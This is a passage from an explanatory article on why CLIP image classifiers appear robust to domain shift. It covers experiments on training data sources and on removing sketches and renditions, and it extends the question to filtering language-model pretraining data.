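and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. Suppose a batch has two pairs, T is 0.05, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. Then p is 73%, and training pushes it higher.

To classify an image, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. This requires no labelled examples.

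Classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of its test set. CLIP lost only about 6, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recount in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP also lost less on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions.

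ImageNet's training images are nearly all photographs, so an ImageNet classifier that recognises a sketched dog has generalised to a new domain. CLIP's training images came from the web, which has a lot of drawings, many with captions that name what they depict. If the training data included thousands of sketched dogs, CLIP's accuracy on sketches is closer to in-domain accuracy than to accuracy on a new domain, which many researchers assumed it was.

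### Captions, training objective or data?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the choice of images, the use of captions instead of labels, the wording of the class captions, and the matching objective. They ruled out the amount of data because Miller and colleagues had found that changing it only moves a model along the line.

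One experiment tested whether training on captions makes image classifiers more robust, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags recovered for 463,622 ImageNet training images. One network was trained to match the images with these captions, and another to predict the class labels of the same images. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. However, the caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a difference in robustness would be hard to see at such low accuracies.

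Better evidence comes from YFCC, the collection of captioned photographs that Shi and colleagues also used. CLIP networks trained on 15 million of its images have higher effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it was trained without a language model.

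The other two causes, caption wording and the training objective, mattered little. In more than a hundred tests of different class captions, the wording changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would have. Networks trained with similar matching objectives on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the choice of images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to more diverse training data, but their experiments don't show which property of the data is responsible. A network might recognize a sketch of a dog because varied photographs taught it what dogs have in common, or because its training data included sketches. Shi and colleagues later found that part of YFCC's advantage may also come from using ImageNet as the in-domain test.

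### Why mixing sources can dilute the best one

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP networks on six sources with 5 to 15 million images each, including YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-image site Shutterstock and LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

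They then replaced half of a 15-million-image YFCC training set with LAION images. For a given ImageNet accuracy, the resulting networks' accuracy on new data was between that of networks trained on YFCC alone and on LAION alone. Training on all 30 million images gave the same relation between the two accuracies, and changing the proportions of the two sources moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two networks, each trained on one source, gave about the same effective robustness as training one network on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how adding a source would affect robustness without retraining on the whole pool.

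Their explanation extends the simple model of Miller and colleagues, in which a linear classifier separates two classes. In each dataset, the classes differ along some direction. Call this direction θ in the training data, θ₁ in a test set of photographs and θ₂ in a test set of sketches. With enough data and many input features,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test k) = c · ρ_k · cos(θ_k, θ)

Here ρ_k measures how clearly the classes differ in test k, and c depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training method. Dividing the equation for sketches by the one for photographs gives the slope of the line that relates the two accuracies:

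slope = ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ))

Because c cancels, more data of the same kind moves a classifier along the line but does not change the slope. In a mixture of two sources, θ is the average of their directions, weighted by the size of each source, so the slope is between the two sources' slopes.

In an invented example, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal and all directions have length 1. Source A's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with photographs and 0.4 with sketches, so its slope is 0.5. Source B's cosines are 0.6 and 0.54, so its slope is 0.9. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.54)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.67. Among classifiers that are 80% accurate on photographs, one trained on A would score 66% on sketches, one trained on B 78%, and one trained on the mixture 71%.

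The dilution concerns accuracy on new data relative to ImageNet accuracy. A larger pool can still raise both, so a developer who only needs accuracy on sketches might gain from adding A to B. Also, a linear classifier has to use one direction for every image, while a large network could learn partly separate rules for photographs and sketches.

Nguyen and colleagues did not separate photographs from drawings within their sources. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, while the Reddit images are mostly photographs, so Shutterstock's drawings might explain why it did best on sketches.

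### Separating photographs from renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by removing drawings, paintings, clip art and similar images from the training data. The paper calls these images "renditions" and calls photographs and realistic computer graphics "natural images".

In 2023, members of the same group had removed only the training images that closely resembled test images. CLIP still did well, which seemed to support the view that it generalises. But this filter left in other images of the same style, such as a sketch of a different dog in a different pose. When the researchers later checked the filtered dataset, they found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million images were still renditions.

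For the new experiment, they started with 200 million LAION images, after removing near-duplicates, and built the filter in four steps:

1. Label 19,000 random images by hand, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Collages, images that are mostly text and other unclear cases count as ambiguous.
2. Train several classifiers on 13,000 of these images, and keep 3,000 for choosing settings and 3,000 for testing.
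3. Choose the best classifier for each of the two domains, and set its threshold so that 98% of the images it accepts in the validation data are correct.
4. Run both classifiers on all 200 million images and discard any image that neither domain clearly accepts.

The strict thresholds left 64% of the collection out of both sets. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. One person labelled all 19,000 images, but when two others relabelled the 3,000 test images, the majority agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

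The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because some contained many images from the wrong domain. They labelled 1,000 images from the paintings in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in several styles, and found that 101 were natural. A network can classify those correctly even if it cannot recognise anything in a painting.

### What happened without the renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP networks from scratch on LAION-Natural and on random LAION images. In each comparison, they trained both networks on the same number of images, from 4 million to 57 million. They also made mixtures by replacing 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions.

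The table shows average accuracy for networks trained on 57 million images. The natural tests are five datasets made up mostly of photographs. The rendition tests are ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five DomainNet sets (paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles).

| Training images | Renditions among them | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, original |
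|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | Very few | 39.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Natural, 13 million replaced | 13 million | 39.0% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| Natural, 16 million replaced | 16 million | 38.6% | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| Random LAION images | About 5–8 million | 37.0% | 39.6% | 40.7% |

CLIP trained on natural images, with almost no renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random web images, though it was slightly more accurate on the natural tests. The original test sets understated the drop, because the model trained on natural images scored 4 points higher on them than on the cleaned ones.

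LAION-Natural lacks both renditions and ambiguous images, so it differs from the random images in two ways. The mixtures isolate the effect of the renditions. Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 24 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by only 1 point. Koh and colleagues used the same design to estimate a target drop, so the network without renditions has a target drop of roughly 24 points. Ambiguous images probably help too, because the random images included far fewer clear renditions than the mixtures but gave nearly the same accuracy.

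The size of the training set made little difference to the relative loss of accuracy. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the network trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images, whether each was trained on 4 million images or 57 million.

Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On natural images, networks trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on random LAION images. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, their effective robustness was much lower and closer to that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With 13 million renditions in the mixture, it rose to about the level of networks trained on random LAION images. It also changed greatly on DomainNet's renditions but hardly at all on its photographs.

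Removing renditions from ImageNet made no significant difference to classifiers trained on it. At most about 1% of its training images are renditions, so tests on sketches measured generalisation to a new domain for ImageNet classifiers, but not for CLIP.

#### How far the result goes

The filter may have changed which objects appear in the training data, since some things are more often drawn than photographed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this, but it is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the natural tests cover largely the same classes and accuracy on them did not fall. Errors by the filter would mostly make the drop look too small, because the network would still have trained on some renditions. If 1% of LAION-Natural were renditions, there would be more than half a million of them.

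The largest training set was a seventh the size of OpenAI's, so the conclusion about the original CLIP is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one because the relative loss changed little with size. The network's 17.8% accuracy on renditions is well above chance for tests with 200 or more classes, so it must have learned something from natural images that applies to drawings.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

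Mayilvahanan and colleagues then varied the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. At every size tested, the network did best on the two domains combined when the mixture was fairly balanced. A figure caption gives the best range as one to three renditions per natural image, but the text gives the reverse ratio. Equal numbers fall within both ranges. This comparison weighted the two domains equally, so a developer whose users mostly submit photographs would presumably want more photographs in the mixture.

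Another experiment added renditions to a fixed set of natural images, so the total number of images grew. Networks trained with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images alone were a poor substitute for renditions, but they made each added rendition more useful. Adding renditions also slightly raised accuracy on natural images, though the gains quickly diminished.

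Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones instead of sampling equally from all of them. Given these results, a source that is weak on average can still be worth including if it supplies a domain that the rest of the pool lacks.

### Filtering a language model's pretraining data

The same doubt applies to text. Hendrycks and colleagues credited RoBERTa's robustness to its varied pretraining data, but they could not tell whether the model learned something general from that variety or whether the data included more text like their test sets. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove one kind of text from the pretraining data, fine-tune the model on other text, and test it on the kind they removed.

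A short search found few similar experiments on text, and none that tested an ordinary classifier, such as a sentiment classifier, in this way. Most of this work aims to keep language models from learning particular subjects.

In the most relevant study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents and also removing individual medical tokens, since an article about farming may contain a sentence about infections. With either method, the largest models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Removing tokens lowered scores slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

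Exam questions require medical knowledge, but many classification tasks do not. A sentiment classifier can recognise a complaint about a painkiller without knowing what the drug does. In a test closer to text classification, Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. These were only slightly less accurate with filtered models than with unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But classifiers that used the filtered models struggled to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

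Their explanation is that a model can easily separate text like its training data from text unlike it, even if it understands nothing about the unfamiliar text. If this is right, removing a domain from pretraining could leave a classifier able to recognise that domain but bad at making distinctions within it. Testing only whether the classifier can identify medical text, for example, would not reveal the problem.

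Removing medical tokens also had a different effect from removing medical documents. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens then refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it rarely refused other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

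*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly selective effect in larger models. Filtering out one area of biology lowered scores on that area, with no observed loss elsewhere.

Other data can partly make up for what is missing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check. At the first check in a game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. They also filtered most text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model fell behind on Rust but caught up quickly once they restored the text. Across their experiments, models that had learned more from the remaining data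 generally needed less of the withheld data to catch up, much as CLIP needed fewer renditions after training on more photographs. However, they measured next-token prediction and whether generated code compiled, so it is unclear how far this applies to classification.

In a text counterpart to the mixing experiments, *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and format and found that changing the proportions of each improved scores on standard benchmarks. The researchers chose the proportions to suit two of those benchmarks, so the gains are little evidence of how a model would perform on domains missing entirely from its training data.

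### Why "out-of-domain" is hard to establish for text

Developers of large language models often do not publish their pretraining data. Even when the data are public, researchers usually check only for copies of test examples. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched pretraining text for 13-word runs that also appeared in any of 12 benchmark tasks. In nine of the tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the examples had a match. Matches were more common in the other three, but they came from shared passages and did not reveal the answers.

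Checking for shared runs of 13 words rules out most verbatim copying, but it does not show that the test domain is new. A new restaurant review may share no such run with a web corpus that contains millions of reviews. The 2023 filter for CLIP had the same weakness, because it removed near-copies of the test sketches but left other sketches in.

Searching for a whole domain requires a definition of it. Texture was a workable rule for images, but the strict filter left almost two thirds of the collection unassigned. Text domains overlap more. Novels contain letters, news articles quote telephone calls, and forum posts include product reviews. Even small amounts of text from a domain can matter. Rathi and Radford report that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short French passages in otherwise English documents.

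Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring robustness as the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, without claiming that either is new to the model. This is enough for many developers. If the pretraining data contain plenty of restaurant reviews and users will submit more of them, a high score on restaurant reviews predicts accuracy on the new reviews well, whatever the reason for it. The score is a poor guide to accuracy on text that is scarce on the public web, such as a hospital's internal notes or messages about a product that did not exist when the developer collected the data.

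A direct test on text seems feasible with a small model. Researchers could remove everything that resembles a conversation transcript from a public corpus, then pretrain one model on what remains and another on an equally large random sample of the full corpus. After fine-tuning both on the fiction pairs from MultiNLI, the difference between their scores on the telephone pairs would estimate how much a model gains from seeing transcripts in pretraining. A third model, pretrained on the filtered corpus with some of its text replaced by transcripts, would show whether the transcripts themselves caused the difference.
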